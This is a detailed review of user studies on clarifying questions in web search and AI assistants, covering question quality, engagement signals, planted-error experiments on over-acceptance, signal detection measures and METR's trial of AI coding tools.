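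Tan, Thompson and colleagues collected ratings from both patients and doctors. Three doctors, who didn't know the study's design, reviewed 272 completed conversations. They rated 67.2% of the guided assistants' conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the control's, and found no significant difference in safety. On average, both doctors and patients favoured the guided assistants. But their ratings of the same conversation were not significantly correlated, so a patient's satisfaction was little guide to how a doctor would rate it.

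The trial also followed up two weeks later to find out what happened at the appointment, but only 59 people reported having seen a doctor. Among them, 33 of the 46 who had used a guided assistant (72%) said they had raised the topics they prepared, as did 9 of the 13 from the control group (69%). With so few people, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points.

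## Good and poor clarifying questions in web search

Google's researchers tuned the Wayfinding AI to ask relevant questions. If it had asked worse ones, the same people might have preferred ordinary Gemini. Web search researchers have tested how much the quality of the questions matters by writing good and poor ones and recording how each kind affected people's searches.

Jie Zou led two experiments on good and poor clarifying questions in web search. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) concludes that good questions improve performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones do harm. *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when good and poor questions follow one another.

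Both experiments used search systems that are now outdated. People typed a few words and got a ranked list of web pages, and any clarifying question came from a set the researchers had written beforehand. This let the researchers control the quality of the questions, which is much harder when a language model writes them.

### Three questions about Bellevue

In one of four tasks set by Zou, Sun and colleagues, participants imagined a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, and searched for information about the city. The researchers had prepared clarifying questions at three levels of quality.

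| Quality | Question | Answers to click |
|---|---|---|
| Low | What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York? | History, facilities, address, homepage, contact details |
| Mid | Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska? | Yes; no, Bellevue in Washington |
| High | Which Bellevue are you interested in? | Five places called Bellevue, including the one in Washington |

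The question appeared in a panel above the search results. People could click an answer to add it to their query and rerun the search, or ignore the panel and type a new query. Nobody planning this holiday could give a useful answer to the low-quality question, and clicking any of its answers would bring up pages about a hospital.

Two experts wrote the questions and sorted them by quality. A high-quality question had to be very helpful for the task, clarify the person's intent correctly and be fluent. Pilot users then labelled the questions independently, and the researchers dropped any question on which the pilot users and experts disagreed, leaving six for each task.

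The earlier experiment used similar categories: off-topic, related but not useful, and useful. In one task, people had to find the scientific name of Idaho's state flower. The same question about what they wanted to know about the flower counted as useful if the answers offered with it included "scientific name", and as not useful if they included only things like its colour and growing season.

The experts knew what each participant was looking for, so they could always put the right answer on the list. A real search engine has to guess what the user wants, so its best questions will often be worse than these.

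### What a good question was worth

*Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, 2021), a doctoral thesis, contains an earlier version of the study and the detailed figures for the first experiment. The participants were 106 volunteers from two universities. One group searched with the question panel and the other without it. Everyone saved the pages they thought relevant, and the researchers counted how many of these were correct. They also scored each list of results from 0 to 1, with a higher score when relevant pages were nearer the top.

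| What the person had just done | Correct pages saved from the next results | Quality of those results | Seconds spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched without the panel | 0.73 | 0.27 | 56 |
| Clicked an answer to an off-topic question | 0.07 | 0.12 | 37 |
| Clicked an answer to a related but not useful question | 0.79 | 0.25 | 34 |
| Clicked an answer to a useful question | 1.17 | 0.42 | 74 |

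Useful questions clearly helped people and off-topic ones clearly hurt, but the evidence that middling questions did harm is weaker. People who answered a middling question saved about as many correct pages as people without the panel, in less time. They were significantly lower only on scrolling and time on the page, and either drop could just as well mean that they found things faster.

Over a whole search session, people who were shown a useful question and clicked an answer saved 3.17 correct pages on average, compared with 2.40 without the question panel. They rated their satisfaction at 3.26 out of 5, compared with 2.88. Both differences are about 0.35 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect.

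But participants chose whether to click. Those who saw a useful question and clicked nothing had a mean satisfaction of only 2.70, perhaps because the panel annoyed them or because their searches were going badly for other reasons. A fairer comparison would include everyone who had the panel, whether or not they used it. The percentages in the thesis imply about 251 sessions with the panel and 72 without. On average, people with the panel saved 2.9 correct pages per session and those without it saved 2.4, in almost the same time (208 and 205 seconds). Mean satisfaction was 3.07 with the panel and 2.88 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the panel, with its mixture of good and poor questions, probably helped people find more correct pages but hardly changed how satisfied they were.

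### Mixing good questions with poor ones

Zou, Sun and colleagues recruited 89 paid participants through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in research. One group again searched without questions. The other usually saw a new question after each search, with low-, mid- and high-quality questions in random order. The researchers then compared sessions by question order, such as those with a low-quality question before a high-quality one and those with the reverse. A session with a low-, then a mid-, then a high-quality question counted towards several of these orders, so the sets of sessions overlap.

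Participants rated their overall satisfaction from 1 to 5 and rated helpfulness as positive, neutral or negative. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 when a low-quality question came before a high-quality one, and 3.28 when the order was reversed. Zou, Sun and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression is hard to repair. That's plausible, but the percentages they report imply only about 55 and 75 sessions, so the 0.24-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.44.

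In the earlier experiment, by contrast, participants were most satisfied when they answered a question on their last search (3.62) and less satisfied when they answered on their first (3.27). Timing may not be the cause. People stop searching once they have what they need, so an answer that leads to good results tends to be their last.

In some sessions, the system hid all questions except those of one quality.

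| Questions shown | Satisfaction | Helpfulness: positive / negative | Correct pages saved | Seconds | Correct pages per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% / 50% | 1.86 | 67 | 1.7 |
| After every search, including a high-quality one | 3.32 | 62% / 28% | 2.47 | 109 | 1.4 |
| High-quality only | 3.65 | 72% / 12% | 2.96 | 90 | 2.0 |
| Low-quality only | 3.00 | 22% / 70% | 2.17 | 69 | 1.9 |

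Showing only good questions beat showing all questions on every measure in the table. If the experiment had included only the sessions with a question after every search, its results would have suggested that clarifying questions slow people down and leave them no more satisfied. With only good questions, the same system looks faster and better liked than plain search.

These differences are uncertain too. Only about 25 sessions had only high-quality questions, so the satisfaction gap of 0.33 between them and the sessions with every kind of question has a margin of error of about 0.4. The gap in correct pages is even less certain.

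The quality of search results scored 0.35 per search both in sessions without questions and in sessions that always had questions, including a high-quality one. The total score per session was higher with questions (1.68, versus 0.64 without) because it adds up the scores of all the searches in a session, and people who were shown questions ran many more searches.

### When ratings follow performance

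In both experiments, people who used good questions did better and gave higher ratings. Participants could judge the questions because they already knew what they were looking for. Someone who wants to visit a city in Washington can see that a question about a New York hospital is irrelevant. If they click an answer anyway, they see within seconds that the next page is full of hospital links. Participants also read the results and decided which pages to save, so they could see much of what the researchers scored.

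An assistant's finished answer gives people less information to judge it by than a page of search results does. The assistant may ask a relevant question about budget and then recommend something that breaks one of the user's other requirements. Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions raised satisfaction and that people spent less time checking the answers.

Even in web search, ratings did not closely match performance. Sessions with only low-quality questions got the worst ratings in the table above, yet people in them saved slightly more correct pages per minute than people who had no questions. There were about 23 such sessions, so the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the poor questions did lasting damage to the search. People may have just disliked them and typed a new query.

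Satisfaction and helpfulness ratings were also inconsistent. Participants who saw no questions were as satisfied as those who saw one after every search, but far fewer called the system helpful. Among those who saw no questions, 57% called it helpful in the first experiment and 25% in the second, although satisfaction was higher in the second. These participants may not have known what the helpfulness item referred to. The helpfulness ratings are therefore more reliable for comparing kinds of questions than for comparing questions with no questions.

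People who searched less often also found poor questions harder to spot. In the first experiment, people who used search engines only weekly clicked answers to 31% of the questions they saw, and 33% of those clicks were on a correct answer. Daily users clicked answers to 24% of the questions, and 55% of their clicks were on a correct answer. Zou concludes that a new search feature can confuse less experienced people.

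### What a click shows

Search companies can't give every user a questionnaire, so they often judge a question by engagement, meaning how often people click, hover over or otherwise interact with it. Engagement was good for identifying irrelevant questions. In the first experiment, people clicked an answer to 62% of useful questions, 17% of related but not useful ones and 11% of off-topic ones.

It was much worse at separating high-quality questions from mid-quality ones. In the second experiment, people clicked on 66% of mid-quality questions and 63% of high-quality ones. The mid-quality question about Nebraska shows why, since anyone who clicks "no, Bellevue in Washington" still gets the results they want. In the first experiment, people moved the mouse over related but not useful questions more often than over useful ones, so a company that treated hovering as a sign of interest would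 have promoted the wrong questions. Zou thinks people were confused by a sensible question with no sensible answer.

Developers train systems on signals such as clicks. Zou, Sun and colleagues built a model to predict when to show a question, and counted a question as worth showing if somebody had clicked on it. The model was right 75.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for always or never showing one. But it learned to predict clicks, and in their data high-quality questions didn't get more clicks than mid-quality ones.

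Time spent on a page is just as ambiguous. The researchers tend to read more scrolling and longer visits as a sign that people found the results promising. In the second experiment, people who saw no questions scrolled more and stayed longer on each page than people shown any of the question sequences. They may have found plain search more engaging, or they may have had to look harder for what they needed.

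### Answering 21 questions for $2.50

An earlier experiment seems to show that people will tolerate many questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $2.50 to find an assigned product. Participants read its description, which then disappeared. The system asked whether various terms were relevant to the product, and participants replied "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each reply they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products, and they could stop at any time.

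For 53 participants, the system replaced mistaken replies with the correct answer from the product description. These participants answered 11.4 questions per product on average, with a median of 7. For another 48, the system used every reply as given, including the 12% that contradicted the description. They answered 21 questions on average, with a median of 14.

| | System used correct answers | System used people's own answers |
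|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Would use such a system in future | 61% | 40% |

The people who answered the most questions liked the system least. The number of questions people answered mostly reflects how long the system took to find the product and how determined they were to finish the task, so it doesn't show how willing they were to answer.

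In at least some studies, people say they are willing to answer fewer questions than they actually answered. About half of the 11.4-question group said they were willing to answer 6 to 10. In *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 crowd workers answered an average of 9 questions per product but said they were willing to answer 6. However, the 21 workers in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) answered 15 on average, and 71% of them said they would answer between 10 and 20. What people say probably depends on how well the session has just gone.

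Paid participants have accepted a task and expect to finish it. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu also admitted only workers with a record of good performance, and removed anyone who seemed to answer at random. Zou acknowledges in the thesis that participants had no other way to search, because they couldn't retype the query or filter the products. A shopper at home can do both, or go to another shop. *CoSearcher*, a study of simulated searchers, warns that future users may be less cooperative and less patient than the people in such experiments.

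The first web-search experiment is a better guide to ordinary use because its volunteers were free to ignore the questions. They clicked an answer to about a quarter of the questions they saw. The rate fell from 40% on the first search to 21% on the third and 11% on the fourth. These rates don't transfer directly to a commercial product, because the volunteers knew they were in a study and the researchers had warned them that some questions would be irrelevant. But the decline suggests that people give an assistant only one or two chances to ask something useful.

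### What makes a question useful

Rahmani and colleagues used the labelled Bing questions described earlier to look for features that useful questions share. People were more likely to rate a question as good if it asked about a particular aspect of the topic than if it merely asked them to rephrase their request. Questions also helped more when the original query was short. In the larger of their two collections, 65% of questions with two possible answers were rated good, compared with 85% of those with five.

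One of the best-rated forms was "What would you like to know about" followed by the topic. In one collection, 94% of the labels for such questions were "good". Zou, Sun and colleagues' low-quality Bellevue question also has this form, but it fails because it is about the wrong Bellevue. A question with a well-chosen template can therefore still fail if the system misunderstands the request.

The findings are correlations. The larger collection has 1,034 labels but only 22 distinct questions, so an advantage for one template could come from one or two well-chosen examples. Very few labels were "bad", so the comparison is mostly between good and fair questions. Rahmani and colleagues asked seven experts what makes a question useful. The experts put natural wording and relevance near the top and gave little weight to covering many aspects of the query at once.

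### Questions written by language models

Language-model assistants write their questions in response to the request, so they should seldom confuse a city with a hospital. Their poor questions are more likely to resemble the middling ones in Zou's experiments. They sound sensible but ask about something the user has already said or doesn't care about. Users find it harder to recognise that such questions waste their time, and the problem may not be apparent from clicks or replies either.

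M R and colleagues' image experiment showed that question quality still matters with these assistants. Most other recent user studies, including Zheng and colleagues' experiment, vary whether the assistant asks clarifying questions but not the quality of its questions.

People can also prefer a form of question that leads to worse search results. In *Do Images Clarify?*, Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) had 73 people answer clarifying questions with and without pictures, such as a question about styles of wedding dress. People strongly preferred the pictures, but their replies to text-only questions led to better search results because they described what they wanted more fully without a picture. Their task was to write the reply, so they probably couldn't tell that the pictures had made the search worse. In a second task, where people rewrote their original query, pictures improved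 the results.

Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-CQ* that researchers still know little about how a language model's prompt affects the quality of its clarifying questions. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions because their prompts differ by a few lines.

### What a study should report about its questions

Suppose 70% of people prefer the clarifying system after a good question, and 30% do after a poor one. Then 60% will prefer it overall in a study where three quarters of its questions are good, but only 40% will in a study where a quarter are. Both studies could accurately describe their results as preference for "an assistant that asks clarifying questions", and a reader who saw only the percentages would think the studies contradicted each other.

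To prevent this, researchers should publish the questions their participants saw and any answer options, since adding one answer changed the Idaho question's category. They should also ask people who know the participant's goal, but not the participant's rating, to label a sample of the questions for quality. Researchers can then report the share of poor questions, and readers can check whether preference differs between people who got good questions and people who got poor ones.

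The report should also give the number of questions per person, their order, and whether people could skip them. If they could, it should give the number who did and include them in the main comparison. Excluding them would have roughly doubled the apparent gain in satisfaction in Zou's first experiment, from 0.19 to 0.36 points.

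## An experiment that planted errors in the answers

Someone who feels well understood after a clarifying question, even a good one, may see less reason to check the answer. Zheng and colleagues put mistakes into an assistant's answers and recorded how long people spent on the answers and whether they accepted them. People who had first answered clarifying questions were more satisfied but accepted more of the faulty answers.

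Each of the 180 participants handled three everyday decisions drawn from a set of six. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got each recommendation immediately. In both groups, each participant got one recommendation that met every stated requirement and two that each broke one.

### A preference respected and a deadline missed

In one scenario, participants had to choose a smart lock, arrange its installation and give a neighbour access to look after a cat. Each part of the decision had a firm requirement, which stayed on screen beside the chat, and a preference that the request did not specify.

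| Part of the decision | Requirement | Preference the assistant could ask about | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The quoted set-up includes a keypad | Replace the old deadbolt or keep it | The keypad costs extra |
| Installation | Finished within one week | Fit it yourself or pay someone | A mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive |
| Access | The neighbour can get in every day from the 12th to the 22nd | Leave access on throughout or approve each visit | Access lasts seven days from the 12th |

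For example, a participant might tell the assistant that they would rather fit the lock themselves. The correct answer recommends doing so, at no charge, and says the job can be finished within five days. The faulty answer gives the same recommendation and price but says the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive, which misses the deadline. A participant who checks only whether the answer follows their preference will not notice the error.

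Language models wrote four versions of each paragraph in advance, a correct one and a faulty one for each of the two preferences. Two researchers checked every version, and a program assembled the answers from these paragraphs. In the clarifying group, the assistant asked about two of the three parts, and the program followed the participant's replies. It chose a preference at random for the third part, and for all three parts in the other group. Each of the 18 planted errors concerned a matter that the assistant had asked some participants about but not others. A difference between those two cases therefore can't be due to some errors being easier to spot.

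Participants could find every error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. Zheng and colleagues chose this kind of error after a pilot with 21 people. Six of them caught a broken requirement, but only one caught a factual error, which they could have found by checking the linked sources. People may therefore accept false facts even more often than they accepted the errors in the main experiment.

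After reading an answer, participants either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant, or chose to use the answer as it was (unchanged acceptance).

### What people reported and what they did

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | No questions | Clarifying questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the assistant | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| Assistant understood what mattered to me | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
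| Needed to double-check the plans | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| Had many requirements and preferences to keep track of | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.013 |
| Response was useful | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.15 |
| Evaluating the response was mentally demanding | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.53 |
| Trust in the assistant (three items) | | | 0.14 or higher |

As with Google's health chatbot, people felt better understood by the assistant that asked clarifying questions. But they did not find its answers significantly more useful, and the difference in satisfaction was barely statistically significant.

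| Behaviour | No questions | Clarifying questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds reviewing the answer | 81 | 55 | 0.003 |
| Seconds deciding what to do with it | 81 | 60 | 0.024 |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Named the planted error in a request | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |

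A few very slow readers probably raised the average review time in the group without questions. Using a statistical model that gives such readers less weight, Zheng and colleagues estimate a 23% reduction in review time for the clarifying group. That group also reviewed correct answers faster (53 seconds against 76), so the time the other group spent dealing with errors it had found doesn't explain the whole gap.

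On the two time measures combined, the clarifying group spent about 46 seconds less per decision, not counting the time spent answering the questions. Each question set out a benefit and a drawback for two options, so answering it took some thought about the decision. If the two questions took 46 seconds or more, the clarifying group spent at least as long on each decision overall, but did some of its thinking before seeing the answer. That earlier thinking, such as deciding whether to fit a lock yourself, doesn't help you notice an error in the answer, such as the late bracket.

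The rise in acceptance of correct answers is partly a benefit. Requests for a different option on grounds of taste alone fell from 19% of answers to 11%, as you would expect from good clarifying questions. The rise in acceptance of faulty answers is a drawback, but it doesn't prove that people noticed fewer errors. Named errors fell from 38% to 30%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from an 18-point fall to a slight improvement.

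At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants said they had noticed 162 of the 360 errors, but in 24% of those cases they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Some may have thought the error unimportant, and others may have overstated what they had noticed once they knew the solution. Participants may also have overstated how carefully they usually check AI answers. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI, but the two groups together accepted nearly half of the faulty answers.

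### Errors in matters the assistant had asked about

Almost all the extra acceptance of faulty answers involved errors in matters the assistant had asked about.

| Faulty answers | No questions | Questions, but not about the matter with the error | Question about the matter with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph as it was | 57% | 59% | 72% |
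| Named the error in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |

When the assistant's question was about a different part of the decision from the error, people caught the error about as often as those who were asked no questions. In the smart-lock scenario, a question about who should fit the lock would make people more likely to miss the late bracket, but hardly more likely to miss the extra charge for the keypad.

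Taste may explain part of the gap in acceptance between 43% and 60%. The program chose at random in matters the assistant had not asked about, so people had an extra reason to request changes there. But participants made requests based on taste in 13% of those cases and in 9% of cases where the assistant had asked, a difference of only 4 points, compared with 17 points for acceptance. Taste can explain most of the gap only if people reread the paragraphs they disliked, found the errors and then mentioned those instead.

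An assistant can record which parts of its answer depend on the user's replies. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it recheck those parts, since users are least likely to catch errors there. They also suggest showing users which requirements the assistant has verified, but warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people check it even less. They haven't tested either idea.

### Readier to accept, but hardly better at judging

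An acceptance rate reflects both how well people can tell good answers from bad ones and how ready they are to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. Suppose each answer gives the reader some impression of how sound it is. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but there is a lot of overlap, and the reader accepts any answer that makes a good enough impression. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

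sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here H is the share of correct answers that people accept, and F is the share of faulty answers they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell correct answers from faulty ones, and a higher d′ means they can tell them apart better. A c of 0 means they don't lean towards accepting or rejecting answers, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting.

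| Group | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.66 | −0.38 |

Zheng and colleagues published the acceptance rates but not d′ or c, which were calculated for this report by pooling the decisions of everyone in each group.

Sensitivity (d′) barely changes, while readiness to accept an answer (c) changes much more. If people saw a correct and a faulty answer side by side, a d′ of 0.56 would mean picking the correct one about 65% of the time, and a d′ of 0.66 about 68%. If all the decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.23 on the change in c and 0.47 on the change in d′. Each person made three decisions, so the margin for c should be somewhat wider, but the interval probably still excludes zero. The experiment could easily have missed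 a moderate rise or fall in sensitivity.

Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data only from people with similar sensitivity and criteria, and these participants may well have differed in both. But each person judged only one correct answer and two faulty ones, which is too few to calculate an individual's sensitivity and criterion. *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) supports pooling when each person makes few decisions, because in its computer simulations the pooled estimate was then less biased than an average of individual estimates.

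A bigger problem is that the calculation counts every rejection of a correct answer as a misjudgement. Someone who wants to fit the lock themselves has good reason to reject a plan that sends an installer, even if the plan meets every requirement. Such rejections were more common in the group without questions, where the program had to pick the options at random. The shift in c therefore comes partly from answers that suited people better and only partly from lower standards.

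Other kinds of AI assistance can also change how readily people say yes without improving their judgement. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who received an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people who worked alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity or accuracy. People who could explore the evidence with an AI tool but got no recommendation needed about as much evidence as those who worked alone. Both groups in Zheng and colleagues' experiment received a full recommendation, so the questions changed people's readiness to accept beyond any effect of the recommendation itself.

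### How often the assistant is wrong

Accepting answers more readily can be reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as using a criterion for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes, so the same criterion can be sensible for choosing a restaurant and reckless for choosing a drug dose. How often the assistant is right also matters. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, where the AI was right 77% of the time. When correct advice conflicted with people's own first judgement, they adopted it in only 34% of cases. They would have done better overall by accepting advice more readily.

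Two thirds of the answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were faulty, far more than most people would tolerate from a real assistant. The table below uses the experiment's acceptance rates to estimate how often people would make the right decision with other shares of faulty answers. A decision counts as right if the person accepts a correct answer or asks for changes to a faulty one.

| Share of answers that are faulty | Right decisions per 100, no questions | Right decisions per 100, clarifying questions |
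|---|---|---|
| 67% | 61 | 57 |
| 54% | 61 | 61 |
| 10% | 61 | 73 |

If accepting a faulty answer is as harmful as asking for an unnecessary change, the clarifying group does worse only when more than about 54% of answers are faulty. If accepting a faulty answer is five times as harmful, that threshold drops to about 19%.

These figures also assume that people would keep the same acceptance rates, which is unlikely because someone who has just caught an error has a reason to look for another. If errors were rare, both groups would probably check less, and nobody knows whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

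Participants also had nothing to lose by making a mistake. None of them would actually have to wait two weeks for a lock, and everyone who finished and passed the attention checks got the same £0.20 bonus. People with a real deadline would probably check the delivery date more carefully. On the other hand, the answers were only about 200 words long, and tired readers could more easily miss an error in a longer one.

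### When people say the questions made them trust the answer

In the clarifying group, 81% of participants agreed at least slightly that being asked questions made them trust the final response more. But the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three items that measured trust.

The two results can both be correct. The 81% refers to trust in the response, while the three items measured trust in the assistant. The clarifying group was more confident about using the response unchanged (68 out of 100, against 61). The 81% also includes people who felt only a slight effect. If everyone in the 81% gained half a point of trust on a seven-point scale, the group's average would rise by only 0.4, which a study of this size could easily miss.

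Still, the statement is a poor way to measure an effect. To respond to it, people have to compare their trust with what it would have been if the assistant had asked nothing, and they never used a version that asked nothing. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Developers have a similar difficulty when they estimate how much time an AI tool saved them, because they have to imagine doing the work without it.

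People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) discuss a poll of Alabama voters about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate accused of sexual misconduct. When asked whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock argue that such people mostly mean that they support the candidate, not that their support has grown. Similarly, a participant who trusted the assistant's answer could agree that its questions had increased that trust, even if they would have trusted the answer anyway.

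Graham and Coppock recommend asking two questions instead. A study of the assistant would ask people how much they trust the answer and how much they think they would have trusted it if the assistant had asked nothing. The researchers compared the results of both methods with those of randomised experiments. According to the later *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, questions about change gave the wrong direction of effect in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the paired questions did so in 3 of 20. This study has two randomised groups, so comparing their ratings is better than either method, because participants don't have to imagine the alternative.

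### Why people might check less

Zheng and colleagues discuss three explanations. One is grounding, which Clark and Brennan described as a joint effort to reach understanding. After the assistant asks who will fit the lock and uses the reply, people may feel that the whole installation is settled, even the deadline, which nobody discussed. This would explain why people in the clarifying group reported less need to double-check while their general trust in the assistant hardly changed.

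Another possible explanation is personalisation. People may skim a paragraph that matches what they have just said because it looks like a considered response to their needs. In that case, the effect comes from the content of the answer rather than the conversation before it. Both explanations predict that people will miss more errors in matters the assistant asked about, so that result can't distinguish between them.

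The third is familiarity. People who have already weighed two options can read about them faster. Zheng and colleagues think this may account for some of the time saved, but not for the lower need to double-check or the extra errors that people accepted. Familiarity could still contribute to those errors if people looked for the option they had chosen and skipped the rest of the paragraph.

Zheng and colleagues favour a combined explanation, in which personalisation explains where people accepted more errors and grounding explains a general drop in checking. The evidence for a general drop is mixed. People who were asked questions said they felt less need to check the plans as a whole, but they named errors in matters the assistant hadn't asked about about as often as the group without questions did (37% against 38%). The review times cover the whole answer, so they don't show which paragraphs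 people skimmed.

A further experiment could separate these explanations by having everyone choose their preferences on a form before using the assistant. For one group, the assistant would use the form without asking anything, and for the other, it would ask about the same preferences again in conversation. Both groups would then know the options and get answers that fit their preferences equally well. If the group that was asked again still accepted more errors, grounding would be the likely cause.

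### Feeling understood by a teammate

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, studied a simpler way for an AI to show that it understands someone. In their game, a person walks towards one of several numbered stations while an AI teammate tries to work out which one and fetch the right tool. Of the 279 players, one group always saw which stations the AI still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and the third never saw them.

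The display made almost no difference to the number of steps players needed (p = 0.97) or the time they took (p = 0.93). Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11). Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration. They base this on players' written comments, which they analysed with ChatGPT. About 36% of players without the display said the AI's behaviour confused them, and 49% of those who always saw it described trying to steer the AI.

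This is weak evidence of better perceived collaboration. Players can describe how they steered a teammate without rating the teamwork highly, and 45% of those with the button still complained that the AI was inefficient or unresponsive. The researchers also told ChatGPT to look for differences between the groups, which made it likely to report some, although one of them reviewed its analysis. The finding that performance did not improve is better supported, because the game counted every step.

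The AI in this game showed what it believed but never asked anything. Amitai and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Mannem, Macke, Stone and Mirsky, in which a robot asked people what they intended to do. People felt that the question interrupted them, but the researchers measured no loss of performance. Users can therefore underrate an assistant that asks questions as well as overrate it.

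## Developers' expected, remembered and measured time savings

Few studies collect a forecast, a retrospective estimate and a measured gain from the same people, so few can show whether users overrated or underrated an assistant. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, collected all three in a 2025 trial of AI coding tools. The trial didn't test clarifying questions specifically, so it can't show whether they save time. It is still useful for judging studies of them, because the developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

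### Real tasks, randomly assigned

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do their normal work.

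Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and tried to split up any that would take more than two hours. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly assigned the task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

METR's developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so the tool couldn't affect how they defined it. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished updates, and an AI tool can raise those counts just by writing longer code. People can also save time by doing worse work. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people spent less time on answers and accepted more errors. METR's developers couldn't easily save time this way because they had to get their code ready to merge into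 the project, usually after another developer had reviewed it.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now very old. In a sample of screen recordings of these tasks, developers never prompted an AI in 16% of cases. The trial therefore measures the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it.

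METR expresses the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A value of −50% means that tasks took half the time, and +100% means that they took twice as long.

By simple division, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But chance had made those tasks slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, on average, against 106 minutes for the other tasks. Becker and colleagues allowed for this with a regression, which in effect compares tasks with the same forecast:

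log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and S = e^β − 1. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, so β is about 0.17.

### Expected to save 14 minutes, lost 11

The table converts each figure into minutes for a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Where the figure comes from | Change in time | Minutes for a one-hour task |
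|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 |
| Developers' retrospective estimate | −20% | 48 |
| Measured | +19% | 71 |

For each such hour, the developers expected to save 14 minutes and afterwards thought they had saved 12, but they actually lost 11. Their estimates hardly changed after many hours of using the tools.

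The experts' forecasts were even further off, even though they knew the trial's design, the projects involved and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. METR also offered them up to $50, or $100 in about a third of cases, for an accurate forecast.

Developers forecast each task separately but gave one estimate for all of them at the end. The exit survey asked how much AI had decreased or increased the time they took, and they answered with a multiple of speed, such as 2 for twice as fast or 0.5 for half as fast. The question allowed for either result, so its wording doesn't explain their optimism. Poor memory might explain some of it, since METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task.

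The 95% interval for the measured slowdown is 2% to 39%, or 61 to 83 minutes for the one-hour task, so the slowdown is only just statistically significant. The interval widened somewhat when Becker and colleagues used a method that accounts for the small sample of 16 developers. The evidence that the developers misjudged their savings is much stronger, because even 61 minutes is well above the 48 minutes they estimated.

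### Logging a time and judging a saving

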